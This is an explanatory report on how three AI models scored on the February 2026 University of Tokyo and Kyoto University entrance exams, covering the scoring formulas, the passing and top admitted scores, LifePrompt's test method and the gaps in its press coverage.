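# Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 2026 Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams

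## The Tokyo and Kyoto exams and how they are scored

In April 2026, LifePrompt, a Tokyo company that helps firms adopt AI, published three AI models' marks on the February 2026 entrance exams for the University of Tokyo and Kyoto University. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored higher than OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking in the University of Tokyo's humanities stream, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the three on the Japanese history exam. ChatGPT had the highest reported science total for the University of Tokyo, and most of the press coverage was about ChatGPT alone.

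The University of Tokyo and Kyoto University both choose their students overwhelmingly by exam. For 2026, Tokyo offered 2,958 places through its general exam and about 100 through recommendation by schools, according to its guide for applicants, *東京大学で学びたい人へ*.

### The Common Test and the second-stage exam

An applicant to either university takes two exams. The first is the Common Test, a national multiple-choice entrance test held each January, which took place on 17 and 18 January in 2026. Obunsha's *2026年共通テストの結果を総まとめ！* (2026), a data summary from an education publisher, reports that about 464,000 of roughly 496,000 applicants sat the test. Average marks fell that year, mainly because Japanese, informatics, physics and one of the mathematics papers were harder than before.

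The second is the second-stage exam. Each university sets its own, and applicants answer largely in writing. Both universities held theirs on 25 and 26 February 2026. Kyoto reserved 27 February for interviews with medical applicants, and Tokyo's guide also lists that date.

The Common Test has two uses. First, a university with too many applicants can use it as a filter, rejecting those with low scores before the second stage. In 2025 the lowest score that passed Tokyo's filter ranged from 717 to 814 out of 1,000, depending on the category. Kyoto's Faculty of Law may apply a filter when applicants outnumber places by more than about 3.5 to one. Kyoto's medical course requires at least 700 out of 1,000 and then keeps roughly three applicants per place. Kyoto's filter excluded few applicants in 2026, with 832 of 837 passing in Law and 254 of 267 in Medicine.

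The Common Test result then counts towards the final score. Bernama's *ChatGPT Gets Full Marks In 9 Japan Unified University Entrance Exam Subjects* (2026), a Kyodo News story, reports that ChatGPT scored 97 per cent across 15 subjects in LifePrompt's run of the January test, with web search blocked. The story has no Common Test result for Gemini or Claude, and an admission score can't be calculated from the February papers alone.

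### Tokyo's 550 points

Tokyo adds the two exams together on a scale of 550. The formula appears in the University of Tokyo's *令和７(2025)年度 一般選抜（前期日程）第１段階選抜合格者成績及び第２次学力試験合格者成績* (2025), the official table of successful applicants' scores:

combined total = (Common Test result ÷ 1,000 × 110) + second-stage marks (out of 440)

The Common Test was out of 900 points until 2025, when a 100-point informatics paper was added. Each Common Test point is now worth 0.11 of a point in the combined total, while every second-stage mark counts in full, so the second stage makes up 80 per cent of the score.

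ChatGPT's January result shows how small an advantage the first part can give. Its score was also 97 per cent on the subjects usually taken by applicants to Humanities I, the Tokyo category centred on law and politics, which converts to 106.7 points out of 110. Kawaijuku, a large exam-preparation school, estimated that an applicant with 89 per cent on the Common Test, or 97.9 points, has an even chance of entering the same category. A near-perfect January score therefore gives a lead of about nine points over a borderline human applicant, and a single answer in February can make a bigger difference.

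The two streams divide the 440 second-stage points in the university's formula differently. The humanities stream customarily gives 120 points to Japanese, 80 to mathematics, 120 to history and geography, and 120 to a foreign language. The science stream customarily gives 80 to Japanese, 120 to mathematics, 120 to the sciences, and 120 to a foreign language. Because Japanese and mathematics swap weights, a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in Japanese will look better in the science stream even if its score rate on each subject is the same in both.

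Applicants also choose some of their papers. Humanities applicants take two from Japanese history, world history and geography, and science applicants take two from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. Each paper is worth 60 points, so more than a quarter of the second-stage marks depend on this choice. Suppose a model would score 50 in world history, 45 in geography and 30 in Japanese history. Its total would be 95 on the best pair and 75 on the worst. A reported Tokyo total therefore means little without knowing which two papers it includes, and two models' totals are comparable only if both took the same pair.

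### Kyoto's Faculty of Law and Faculty of Medicine

Each Kyoto faculty sets its own weights, and Kyoto University publishes them in its admission rules for 2026, *令和８年度 京都大学 一般選抜 学生募集要項* (2025). The Faculty of Medicine has two departments with different scales; the figures here are for the medical course, which trains doctors. The table compares them with those for the Tokyo division.

| | Tokyo, humanities | Tokyo, science | Kyoto, Law | Kyoto, Medicine |
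|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 120 | 80 | 150 | 150 |
| Mathematics | 80 | 120 | 150 | 250 |
| History and geography | 120 (two papers) | none | 100 (one paper) | none |
| Sciences | none | 120 (two papers) | none | 300 (two papers) |
| Foreign language | 120 | 120 | 200 | 300 |
| Second-stage total | 440 | 440 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Common Test, rescaled | 110 | 110 | 285 | 275 |
| Combined total | 550 | 550 | 885 | 1,275 |

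The Common Test makes up almost a third of the combined total at Kyoto Law, against a fifth at Tokyo. Kyoto Law scores the test out of 950, because it counts informatics at half weight, and multiplies the result by 0.3. This weighting favors AI models that do very well on multiple-choice papers, so a high total at Kyoto Law is weaker evidence of good written answers than one at Tokyo.

Medicine rescales each subject separately. Japanese, mathematics, science, a foreign language, and history or civics are worth 50 points each, and informatics is worth 25. The original test gives mathematics 200 points and the one history or civics paper 100, so a point lost in history lowers a medical applicant's rescaled score twice as much as a point lost in mathematics.

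A Law applicant picks one paper from Japanese history, world history and geography. A medical applicant picks two from physics, chemistry and biology, but cannot choose earth science. Those two papers carry 300 of the 1,000 second-stage marks. The Law mathematics paper leaves out the complex plane and Mathematics III, the most advanced school course, both of which a medical applicant has to know.

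Kyoto also interviews medical applicants about their fitness to become doctors or medical researchers and weighs the interview together with the exam results. Under its rules, an applicant can fail regardless of marks. AI models cannot take the interview, so a model that scores above the medical passing score has done well enough on the exams to get in, but this doesn't establish that Kyoto would have admitted it.

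### What a written answer has to contain

Candidates earn marks on the Common Test by choosing the right option, however they arrived at it, but on the second-stage exams they must also show their working.

This is clearest in mathematics. In its guide, the University of Tokyo asks applicants to explain their reasoning clearly enough for another person to follow, and it values the ability to think mathematically above knowledge of formulas. Kyoto University goes further in its rules, treating a logically correct path to the answer as being as important as the answer. If a question asks for the largest value of an expression, for instance, the candidate has to show that the expression reaches that value and can never exceed it. A model should therefore lose marks for giving the right number without justification, but keep most of them if it makes a mistake in the last line of a sound derivation.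 Kyoto also tries to avoid questions that can be solved by a memorised method and favours problems that combine several parts of the syllabus.

The history exams require essays of a set length, so applicants have to choose what to include. Tokyo tests whether they can connect pieces of knowledge and argue from them, sometimes using maps or charts, and stresses in its guide that the facts needed do not go beyond the school curriculum. Kyoto similarly says that its Japanese history paper requires applicants to get the events right and explain them in a reasoned order. Language models are very good at recall, but recall earns only some of the marks.

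Tokyo's Japanese paper tests modern Japanese, classical Japanese and classical Chinese, for science as well as humanities applicants. Nearly all the answers are written, and at least one question always requires a fairly long piece of prose. The passages in Kyoto's Japanese paper range from modern essays and fiction to the mock-classical prose of the Meiji period (1868–1912), and applicants may have to translate older texts into modern Japanese. Kyoto's English paper relies heavily on translation, both from and into English.

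Kyoto's science papers combine recall, calculation and written argument. In physics, some questions require candidates to explain their reasoning. In chemistry, candidates are expected to write proper reaction equations and structural formulas (diagrams of how a molecule's atoms are joined), along with an explanation in words.

Second-stage marks therefore depend partly on judgement. Two competent examiners can disagree about how many marks to deduct for a gap in a proof, or whether an essay has made its point within the space allowed. In LifePrompt's trial, teachers from Kawaijuku marked the models' answers, and the universities had no part in the marking.

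### Passing scores and top scores

The models' totals can be compared with two official figures, the passing score and the top admitted score. These are, respectively, the lowest and highest combined totals among the applicants admitted to a category or faculty.

Tokyo sorts applicants into six categories, three in each stream. Humanities I centres on law and politics, Humanities II on economics, and Humanities III on language, thought and history. Natural Sciences I centres on mathematics, physics and chemistry, while Natural Sciences II includes more biology. Natural Sciences III leads mainly to medicine and is the hardest to enter. All three categories in a stream use the same papers, so one set of marks can be compared with three passing scores.

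The Tokyo scores below are from 2025, the year before the exam the models took, with 2024 figures in brackets. They are only a guide to the scale of the 2026 scores.

| Category | Places in 2026 | Passing score | Average of those admitted | Top admitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities I | 401 | 336.29 (331.02) | 359.74 | 438.54 (441.62) |
| Humanities II | 353 | 332.24 (332.23) | 355.81 | 418.42 (432.66) |
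| Humanities III | 469 | 321.93 (331.09) | 344.12 | 420.03 (426.16) |
| Natural Sciences I | 1,108 | 321.00 (326.24) | 348.86 | 444.05 (446.68) |
| Natural Sciences II | 532 | 313.15 (314.14) | 333.25 | 423.86 (431.30) |
| Natural Sciences III | 95 | 368.67 (380.48) | 395.27 | 473.06 (464.19) |

These numbers may seem low to people used to exams on which a good student gets 90 per cent. The passing score for Natural Sciences III in 2025 was 67 per cent of the full 550 points, and in the other five categories it was between 57 and 61 per cent. The percentages needed in the second stage were lower still. An applicant to Natural Sciences III with a Common Test result of 901, the average among those who got through the filter that year, had about 99 points from that test and needed roughly 270 more from the second stage, or 61 per cent of the marks available there. For Humanities I, the same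 calculation gives about 55 per cent. On these figures, an AI model with a good Common Test result could lose a third of the second-stage marks and still get into any category.

Passing scores also change from year to year. Between 2024 and 2025, the passing score fell by almost 12 points for Natural Sciences III and by nine for Humanities III, but did not change for Humanities II. Top scores shifted by as much as 14 points. A model that beats a 2025 passing score by 50 points would therefore almost certainly have passed in 2026 as well, but a five-point margin is too small to tell.

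Kyoto University published its official 2026 figures in *2026年度 入試の状況等*. Law admitted 316 of the 807 people who sat the exam. The passing score was 558.08 out of 885, and those admitted had an average score of 601.63 and a top score of 734.91. Medicine admitted 105 of 251. Its passing score was 876.62 out of 1,275, and those admitted had an average score of 940.75 and a top score of 1,098.25.

The Kyoto passing scores were 63 per cent of the full total for Law and 69 per cent for Medicine, slightly above those of their nearest Tokyo counterparts the year before. The best medical applicant at Kyoto in 2026 and the best applicant to Tokyo's Natural Sciences III in 2025 each scored 86 per cent.

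## How LifePrompt ran and marked the test

The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* gives the fullest account of LifePrompt's procedure and covers all three models. It summarises a 27 April 2026 report in the Nikkei, Japan's leading business newspaper. Most other press accounts cover only ChatGPT, so some steps are documented for ChatGPT but only likely for Gemini and Claude.

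### From question paper to combined total

LifePrompt scanned the question papers and gave them to ChatGPT as images, according to Japan Forward's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exams* (2026). The model therefore had to read vertical Japanese text, classical Chinese with its small reading marks, graphs and diagrams from the scans. A model that misreads a digit can lose marks on a problem it could otherwise have solved. Nagase, which runs the Toshin exam-preparation schools, separately tested AI models on the same Tokyo exam and noted that they still had trouble interpreting figures.

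Tokyo's English exam also includes a listening section, which images can't convey. The press accounts don't explain whether the models received audio, received a transcript or skipped those questions. They also don't explain how a model that answers in text submitted a graph or a structural formula.

Each model then generated its answers, and teachers from Kawaijuku marked them. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026), a story from the Yomiuri newspaper, specifies that the teachers marked the written answers, so they may not have marked the short factual and multiple-choice ones, which anybody can check against a key. The teachers deducted points from answers that exceeded the length limits, according to The Asia Business Daily. Some of them had also marked the 2025 answers and found the written arguments much better this time.

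The universities' own examiners marked the human applicants. If Kawaijuku's teachers were a little more generous with part marks than those examiners, all three models would gain on the humans, but the order of the models would stay roughly the same. That order depends on whether the teachers marked all three models' answers to the same standard.

LifePrompt then added the Common Test results. It had run that test with the Nikkei in January, according to GMT8 Press' *Participating in the Japanese college entrance exam and achieving good results* (2026). GPT-5.2 Thinking averaged 96.9 out of 100 per subject and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 91.4. Human candidates averaged an estimated 58.1, according to Bursa's *AI models outperform human candidates in Japanese university admissions*.

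On Tokyo's 110-point scale for the Common Test, Gemini trails ChatGPT by about six points. This conversion is rough, because the average weights every subject equally and applicants submit only some subjects. But Gemini probably began the February exam several points behind, so a small difference between the two models' combined totals may have little to do with their written answers.

Neither account of the January test gives Claude's score. LifePrompt presumably had it, since The Asia Business Daily reports that Claude beat the passing score, which is a combined total, in every Tokyo category.

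Finally, LifePrompt compared the totals with the universities' published scores for admitted applicants. For Tokyo, it needed only one humanities total and one science total per model. For the headline comparison, it used the highest score of any admitted applicant in each stream, which in 2026 came from Humanities III and Natural Sciences III. It released the results on 27 April, two months after the exams.

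### The three model versions

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Its "Thinking" version works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 による科学と数学の前進* (2025), dated 11 December, presents GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Pro as the company's strongest models yet for science and mathematics. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 as a "Preview", its label for a model offered before the final release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 the same month.

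The Asia Business Daily describes the three models as each company's most advanced, but at least two had been superseded by the time the exam began on 25 February 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February, according to a table of release dates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Nagase used both newer models for its own test and published the results on 3 March, nearly eight weeks before LifePrompt did.

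LifePrompt may have kept the older versions for consistency. GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro had already taken the Common Test in January, and using a newer Gemini in February would have mixed two models' marks in the combined total. The choice still put Google and Anthropic at a disadvantage. Nagase was still using GPT-5.2 as OpenAI's entry in late February, so LifePrompt seems to have compared OpenAI's current model with Google's and Anthropic's previous ones.

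The release dates also show that none of the models could have learned the February questions in training. All three were released by December 2025, at least two months before anyone sat the exam, and developers stop collecting training text at an earlier date, called the training cutoff. That text very probably included past papers and published solutions, but human applicants study those too.

### Conditions missing from the coverage

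A model could still have found the answers after training by searching the web. LifePrompt blocked web search for the January test and probably did the same for the second-stage exams, though none of the press accounts mentions it. A block matters more on these exams than on a multiple-choice test because Japanese cram schools post sample answers to the Tokyo papers online very soon after the exam, and a model with web access could have copied a complete proof or essay plan.

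The date of the run is also missing. It is relevant to the same problem because a model would have found few solutions to copy on the evening of 26 February but could have found several for every paper by April.

The coverage doesn't include the instructions (prompts) that accompanied the questions. A model given only the scanned page might lose marks that it would keep if told to show every step and stay within the character limit. ChatGPT lost marks for overlong answers, possibly because it counts Japanese characters poorly or because the prompt didn't mention the limit.

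Reasoning settings are another gap. Users can adjust how much work these models do before answering, and a model on a low setting will make more mistakes in a long calculation. Tool access also matters, because a model that can run code can check its arithmetic.

A newspaper test in South Korea shows how such differences can make a ranking harder to interpret. Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, gave English reading and mathematics questions from the national university entrance test to a paid Claude model and to free versions of Perplexity and ChatGPT. Claude answered all 74 questions correctly and Perplexity 71. ChatGPT got all 28 English questions right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics. Jung warns that this was not a controlled ranking, because timings, settings and tool use differed. The Korean results at least show which products were paid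 and which were free. We have no comparable information about the settings used for the Japanese exams.

It's also unclear how many attempts each model had. Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, and Higashida found in *User-Grounded Fidelity Probes* that this can produce a spurious ranking. The Osaka University study measured how far models could get with increasingly nested constructions. On a single trial, the models seemed to rank by capability tier. When Higashida ran the task five times, the differences between three tiers of Claude disappeared. The models still differed in how reliably they could repeat a success, and only GPT-5 got through the deeper nesting on all five runs.

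That study used a narrow task, so its results don't show how much an exam total would vary. But Tokyo's science mathematics paper has only six questions, and a model that starts one of them the wrong way could lose most of the marks for it. A model allowed to submit the best of several attempts would have a clear advantage over one that answered once.

It is unclear from the coverage whether the markers knew which model had written each answer. If they did know, a teacher who expected ChatGPT to be good at mathematics might have treated a gap in its proof as a trivial step left out, but the same gap in another model's proof as an error. The Asia Business Daily reports that the teachers praised OpenAI's mathematics answers and compared them with its 2025 work, so they did learn at some point which answers were OpenAI's, though perhaps only after they had finished marking.

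The Asia Business Daily gives results in world history and Japanese history but none in geography, and its comments on science concern physics and chemistry. Those are probably the pairs of optional papers that counted, though it doesn't confirm this. It also refers to 11 subjects at each university, apparently more than the models needed for one total in each stream. If so, LifePrompt had more marks than it needed and may have counted each model's best pair.

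### LifePrompt and its earlier tests

LifePrompt's business gives it an interest in the results. Satoshi Endo founded the company in 2023, two years after graduating from the University of Tokyo's engineering faculty. His slides for a Tokyo government education meeting, *AI時代の組織の形と身につけていくべき能力* (Endo, 2025), describe its work. The company builds AI agents, which are programs that carry out office tasks through tools such as Slack, email and Zoom. It also prepares firms' internal documents for AI models to use and controls which employees can see which documents.

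The same slides present the entrance exams as a measure of AI performance that most Japanese people know, and conclude that anyone will soon be able to hire a University of Tokyo-level brain cheaply. When the 2026 results came out, Endo again drew a lesson for business, telling Kyodo News that companies need to adopt AI with the next 10 to 20 years in mind (*In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*). High marks are good advertising for a company that sells AI adoption, so the claim that the models beat the human applicants needs independent confirmation. But this gives LifePrompt no obvious motive to favour one maker over another, since the slides don't tie its products to a particular maker's model.

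Endo lists five earlier rounds:

- July 2023: Common Test
- January 2024: Common Test
- March 2024: University of Tokyo exam
- January 2025: Common Test
- March 2025: University of Tokyo exam

Kyoto isn't on the list, so it was probably first included in 2026. Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* dates the start of testing to 2024, perhaps because the July 2023 round was held outside the exam season. On the Common Test subjects usually taken for Humanities I, ChatGPT scored 66 per cent in 2024, 91 per cent in 2025 and 97 per cent in 2026.

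In 2024 LifePrompt tested GPT-4 on the Tokyo exam, and it failed in every category. Accounts of the 2025 result conflict. Kyodo News reports that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, reached the passing score for the first time. In a Yomiuri story carried by Asia News Network, however, a LifePrompt official said that ChatGPT was not even within range of passing "last year".

Kyodo's version is more likely to be right. The official then said that ChatGPT had needed "only two years" to reach the top score, which fits a failure in 2024. The quotation may contain a slip or a mistranslation. Endo's slides from October 2025 don't mention a pass, but his line about a Tokyo-level brain would have been odd after two failures.

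Yomiuri reported that ChatGPT had only 38 of 120 points in science mathematics in 2025, but it could still have passed with that score, so the result doesn't show that the official was right. The lowest passing score in the science stream that year was 313.15. A Common Test result of 91 per cent would have contributed about 100 points. With 38 from mathematics, the model would have needed another 175 (55 per cent) of the 320 points available in Japanese, science and English. Natural Sciences III would have required about 72 per cent on those papers. Kyodo News doesn't specify which categories o1 passed.

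## Total scores and who would have been admitted

In Tokyo's science stream, ChatGPT beat the best human applicant by 50 points and Gemini by about 42. Claude cleared the passing score in every category, but the press accounts don't include its total. The table compares the combined totals with the top admitted scores for 2026.

| Exam | Points available | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Top admitted applicant |
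|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, science | 550 | 503 | 496 | not reported (passed) | 453 |
| Tokyo, humanities | 550 | 452 | not reported (above ChatGPT) | not reported (passed) | 434 |
| Kyoto, Law | 885 | 771 | not reported | not reported (passed) | 734 |
| Kyoto, Medicine | 1,275 | 1,176 | not reported | not reported (passed) | 1,098 |

ChatGPT's totals come from Kyodo News. Gemini's science total comes from The Asia Business Daily. The newspaper also reports that Gemini scored higher than ChatGPT in Tokyo's humanities stream, but it doesn't give Gemini's total.

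### How far ahead ChatGPT and Gemini were

ChatGPT's lead over the top admitted applicant was largest where mathematics and science carry the most weight. It was 9 per cent of the available points in Tokyo's science stream and 6 per cent at Kyoto Medicine, compared with 4 per cent at Kyoto Law and 3 per cent in Tokyo's humanities stream.

The small leads are also less certain, because Kawaijuku's teachers marked the models' answers and Tokyo's examiners marked the human candidates'. About 345 of ChatGPT's 452 humanities points came from the February papers. If the teachers were 5 per cent more generous than the examiners, that added about 17 points to ChatGPT's score, nearly all of its 18-point lead. In the science stream, the teachers would have to have been about 13 per cent too generous to explain ChatGPT's lead and about 11 per cent to explain Gemini's. That seems unlikely, especially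 in mathematics and science, where examiners have less room to disagree.

The models' lead in science is partly due to a drop in human scores. The top admitted score in Natural Sciences III fell from 473.06 in 2025 to about 453 in 2026. Japan Forward notes that many people considered the 2026 mathematics problems difficult, yet ChatGPT got full marks on them. Hard problems lower human scores, which widens the lead of a model that still answers everything correctly. ChatGPT would have beaten the top 2025 score by about 30 points and Gemini by about 23. This comparison is loose because the 2025 questions were different, but both models would probably still have come first.

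Gemini very probably beat every admitted humanities applicant as well. If its combined total was higher than ChatGPT's 452, it scored at least 18 points more than the top applicant. The Asia Business Daily's summary of a Japanese newspaper report could instead mean that the comparison covered only the February papers. In that case, Gemini scored more than ChatGPT's 345 or so in February, and adding roughly 100 points from January gives a total above about 445, which still beats the top applicant. Gemini's lead over that applicant would be in real doubt only if the comparison covered just history and Japanese.

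### Claude and the passing scores

Claude's result is much less precise. The Asia Business Daily reports that Claude exceeded the passing score in all categories, including Tokyo's Natural Sciences III and Kyoto's Faculty of Medicine. This is a strong result, but it gives only a minimum for each of Claude's totals.

For Kyoto, that minimum is 558.08 in Law and 876.62 in Medicine. For Tokyo, Academic Jobs' *Breaking Down UTokyo's 2026 General Selection Announcement* gives a 2026 passing score of about 346 for Natural Sciences III, roughly 22 points lower than in 2025. Another Academic Jobs page lists the highest passing score in the humanities stream as 330.47, for Humanities II.

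The site makes careless mistakes, such as calculating the year's fall in the Natural Sciences I score from the 2025 score for Natural Sciences II. But the changes it gives for Humanities I and Humanities III agree with the university's official 2025 table, and even a 20-point error would not change the result for ChatGPT or Gemini. Gemini's science total was about 150 points above the passing score for Natural Sciences III, compared with about 107 for the best human applicant.

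Claude's science total could therefore be anywhere between about 346 and ChatGPT's 503. It was probably below the top applicant's 453, because the Asia Business Daily's opening names only OpenAI's and Google's models as beating the highest human mark in Natural Sciences III, and it would likely have named Claude too if Claude had done the same. But the article also quotes the Nikkei as placing all three models at the level of Tokyo's top candidates, so Claude presumably did more than barely pass. Neither statement is specific enough to support a numerical estimate of its total.

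Some coverage confused passing with coming first. Gizchina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* (2026), published the day after LifePrompt released its results, states that all three models beat every human applicant. Its list of key points repeats the claim for both universities, and states in the same sentence that Gemini and Claude exceeded the passing scores.

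The claim is right for ChatGPT if "every applicant" means every admitted applicant, since the universities publish scores for admitted applicants. For Gemini, it is right in Tokyo's science stream, very probably right in Tokyo's humanities stream, and unsupported at Kyoto. For Claude, no published total supports it at either university. Japan Forward makes the claim only for ChatGPT.

On marks alone, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would all have earned a place in every Tokyo category. The same is true of ChatGPT and Claude at Kyoto, and probably of Gemini, since the Nikkei judged all three models good enough for medical school, but the coverage gives no specific Kyoto result for Gemini. The totals exclude the interview at Kyoto Medicine and the one Academic Jobs lists for Tokyo's Natural Sciences III.

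### The January test and the seven-point gap

Gemini finished seven points behind ChatGPT in Tokyo's science stream, and most or all of that gap seems to come from the Common Test.

IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* (2026) reports that ChatGPT averaged 96.9 in January, against Gemini's 91.4, and earned full marks in nine subjects, including mathematics, chemistry, informatics, and politics and economics. It scored lowest in Japanese, at 90 per cent. Bursa adds that the models were also weaker in geography, where they could read standard graphs and geometric shapes but lost points on questions about world maps.

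The human average of 58.1 covers everyone who took the test, and applicants to the University of Tokyo score far higher. The university lists an average of 901 out of 1,000 for Natural Sciences III in 2025 and a top score of at least 973 in every category. These scores would probably be somewhat lower in 2026 because the test was harder. Still, Gemini's January result looks like that of a fairly ordinary applicant to Natural Sciences III, and some human applicants may well have matched ChatGPT's. Both models opened a lead over the human applicants in February.

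Gemini's January deficit of 5.5 percentage points is worth about six points in a Tokyo total (0.055 × 110 = 6.05). That accounts for most of the seven-point gap, so ChatGPT was only about one mark ahead on the second-stage papers, out of 440.

This is an estimate based on the 15-subject averages, but the decimals in the published totals let us partly check it. The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exam After Failing Two Years Ago*, the text of a current affairs programme, gives ChatGPT's science total as 503.59 and the top applicant's as 453.60. Each Common Test point adds 0.11 to a Tokyo total. If markers gave only whole marks on the February exam, the decimals must come from the January Common Test.

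A total ending in .59 requires a Common Test result ending in 69. ChatGPT averaged about 97 per cent, so its result would be 969 out of 1,000, which is worth 106.59 points. Its February marks would then be exactly 397 out of 440, or about 90 per cent.

The same reasoning gives the top applicant 960 on the Common Test and 348 on the second-stage papers. (Scores of 860 and 359 also fit, but 860 would be low for the best applicant to the hardest category.) On these figures, ChatGPT's Common Test lead over the top applicant was worth one point, and the other 49 came from the second-stage papers.

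Gemini's total is available only as 496. News outlets reported 503.59 as 503, so they probably dropped the decimals, and Gemini's exact total could be as high as 496.99. Subtracting 100.54 points for its January average leaves between 395.5 and 396.5, so its most likely February mark is 396, one point below ChatGPT's.

ChatGPT's inferred result of 969 out of 1,000 is exactly its 15-subject average. This may be chance, or LifePrompt may have used the average in the formula instead of adding up the subjects a science applicant takes. If it did the same for Gemini, the one-mark gap is close to exact.

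There is more uncertainty if LifePrompt used the proper set of subjects. A science applicant has to take Japanese, worth 200 of the 1,000 points, but can avoid geography, so Gemini's result on the relevant subjects could be better or worse than its average. If it was 94 per cent, ChatGPT would have been about four marks ahead in February. If it was 89 per cent, Gemini would have been one or two marks ahead. Either difference is small, since a single problem on the science mathematics paper is worth about 20 marks.

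In the humanities stream, the combined totals understate Gemini's advantage on the February papers, because it started about six points behind ChatGPT on the January results. If it finished with a higher combined total, it must have scored at least six more marks than ChatGPT in February. That is plausible, given that ChatGPT scored only 25 per cent in world history.

The Common Test would have put Gemini further behind at Kyoto than at Tokyo, because the same 5.5-point difference in averages is worth about 16 points on Kyoto's scale for Law and 15 for Medicine. This may be why The Asia Business Daily credits ChatGPT with the top score at both universities but reports top-level results for Gemini only at Tokyo. Gemini may still have beaten Kyoto's best applicants. With its average Common Test result, it would have needed roughly 79 per cent of the second-stage marks in Law and 85 per cent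 in Medicine to match them. It scored about 90 per cent in science and probably at least 80 per cent in humanities on the Tokyo papers, so both targets were within reach.

### The comparison with human applicants

Satoshi Kurihara, a Keio University professor who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, told Kyodo News that humans and AI should not compete on the same field, because AI excels at absorbing huge amounts of existing data. He considers high marks as natural for an AI model as fast arithmetic is for a calculator. He thinks people are still better at creating new value, and that universities should rethink exams that test the retention of knowledge and the ability to calculate.

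As Kurihara rightly points out, an entrance exam is useful because people who do well on it also tend to have other qualities a university wants, such as being able to learn a new subject over four years. Nobody has shown that this is true of language models. A model with 503 points has answered the questions better than the person with 453, but the university can't infer that it would make a better student.

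The calculator comparison explains the marks less well. GPT-4 was also trained on a vast amount of text, and it failed the Tokyo exam in every category in 2024. Something other than having a large store of data must have changed by 2026, and the largest documented change was in mathematics, where candidates have to construct a written argument. ChatGPT's worst result was in world history, where it should have had all the facts it needed. One would expect the opposite pattern if the exams mainly rewarded stored knowledge.

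These exams can't settle his claim about creating new value, because the examiners already know a solution to every question. His objection also doesn't affect the comparison between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All three learned from enormous collections of text, so any unfair advantage this gives them over an 18-year-old doesn't obviously favor one of them over the others.

The conditions also differ, since a human candidate sits the papers over two days, gets tired and has one chance. The Asia Business Daily's programme reports that ChatGPT took the Tokyo exam without internet search, but doesn't mention whether the same restriction applied to Gemini and Claude.

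The exam results give some support to Endo's advice that companies should adopt AI with the next 10 to 20 years in mind. They show that commercially available models can read difficult Japanese documents, solve hard technical problems and explain the solutions in writing. A company that last tried such a model in 2024 would have a badly outdated idea of what it can do.

But office work differs from an exam in ways that matter for his advice. LifePrompt's (2025) slides for the Tokyo education meeting describe a shift from single tasks, such as writing minutes or summarising a document, to longer jobs in which an AI agent sets a goal, makes a plan, carries it out, checks the result and decides when it has finished. An exam paper provides the goal, most of the plan and all the necessary material, whereas LifePrompt sells companies a service that tidies their documents so that a model can use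 them. A high total is therefore evidence that a model can carry out a well-defined task, but only weak evidence that it can do the rest of the job.

The Asia Business Daily's programme makes much stronger claims than Endo. It treats ChatGPT's result as a sign of trouble for new graduates and predicts that, within five years, most companies will have individual managers handling nearly all tasks with AI agents. That may be right, but the exam totals aren't evidence for the five-year timeline. They don't measure how often a model makes a serious mistake over weeks of work, or how much checking it needs.

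In its own slides, LifePrompt makes a milder recommendation for schools, which is to prepare people to live alongside AI. It recommends teaching pupils to notice when something is wrong and want to improve it, not to fear new things, and to take basic skills seriously, particularly putting ideas into words and thinking logically. This is in some tension with Kurihara's call to rethink the exams. Tokyo and Kyoto already ask candidates to explain their reasoning in words, and a student could have good reason to practise that even though ChatGPT now gets higher marks for it.

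## Mathematics, physics and chemistry

ChatGPT got full marks on five papers: humanities and science mathematics at both universities, and chemistry at Kyoto. Gemini got full marks on three of the four mathematics papers, and Claude on Tokyo's physics paper. These results come from The Asia Business Daily, which reports few other marks in these subjects. For Kyoto, the table uses the Law scale for humanities mathematics and the medical course scale for everything else.

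| Paper | Marks available | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, four papers | Tokyo 80 and 120; Kyoto 150 and 250 | full marks on all four | full marks on three | not reported |
| Tokyo physics | 60 | over 90%, below full marks | not reported | 60 |
| Tokyo chemistry | 60 | over 90%, below full marks | not reported | not reported |
| Kyoto physics | 150 | over 90%, below full marks | not reported | not reported |
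| Kyoto chemistry | 150 | 150 | not reported | not reported |
| Biology, both universities | Tokyo 60; Kyoto 150 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The newspaper gives ChatGPT's "over 90%" for physics and chemistry in general, without naming a university, so applying it to each exam paper is an assumption. "Not reported" means not reported in the press. LifePrompt's own accounts of the 2025 and 2026 tests, posted on the blogging site note.com, may include marks that the newspapers left out. Kyushu University's lecture slides, *情報科学DSパート第2回 AIと機械学習* (2026), link to both accounts.

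### What the marks imply about each model

ChatGPT lost very few marks in these subjects. If it scored over 90 per cent on both Tokyo science papers, it lost fewer than 12 of the 240 marks for mathematics and science. Its total implies that it lost about 43 marks in the February science-stream exam, so it must have lost more than 30 of them in Japanese and English. At Kyoto Medicine, it got full marks on the mathematics and chemistry papers, which are worth 400 of the 1,000 second-stage marks.

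The Kyoto chemistry result is slightly odd, because candidates are expected to draw structural formulas in that exam. Either ChatGPT managed to draw them or the teachers accepted a substitute, such as a formula typed as text.

The coverage doesn't identify the mathematics paper on which Gemini lost marks, or how many it lost. The Asia Business Daily mentions the three perfect scores in a sentence about Tokyo, but Tokyo sets only two mathematics papers, so at least one was on a Kyoto paper.

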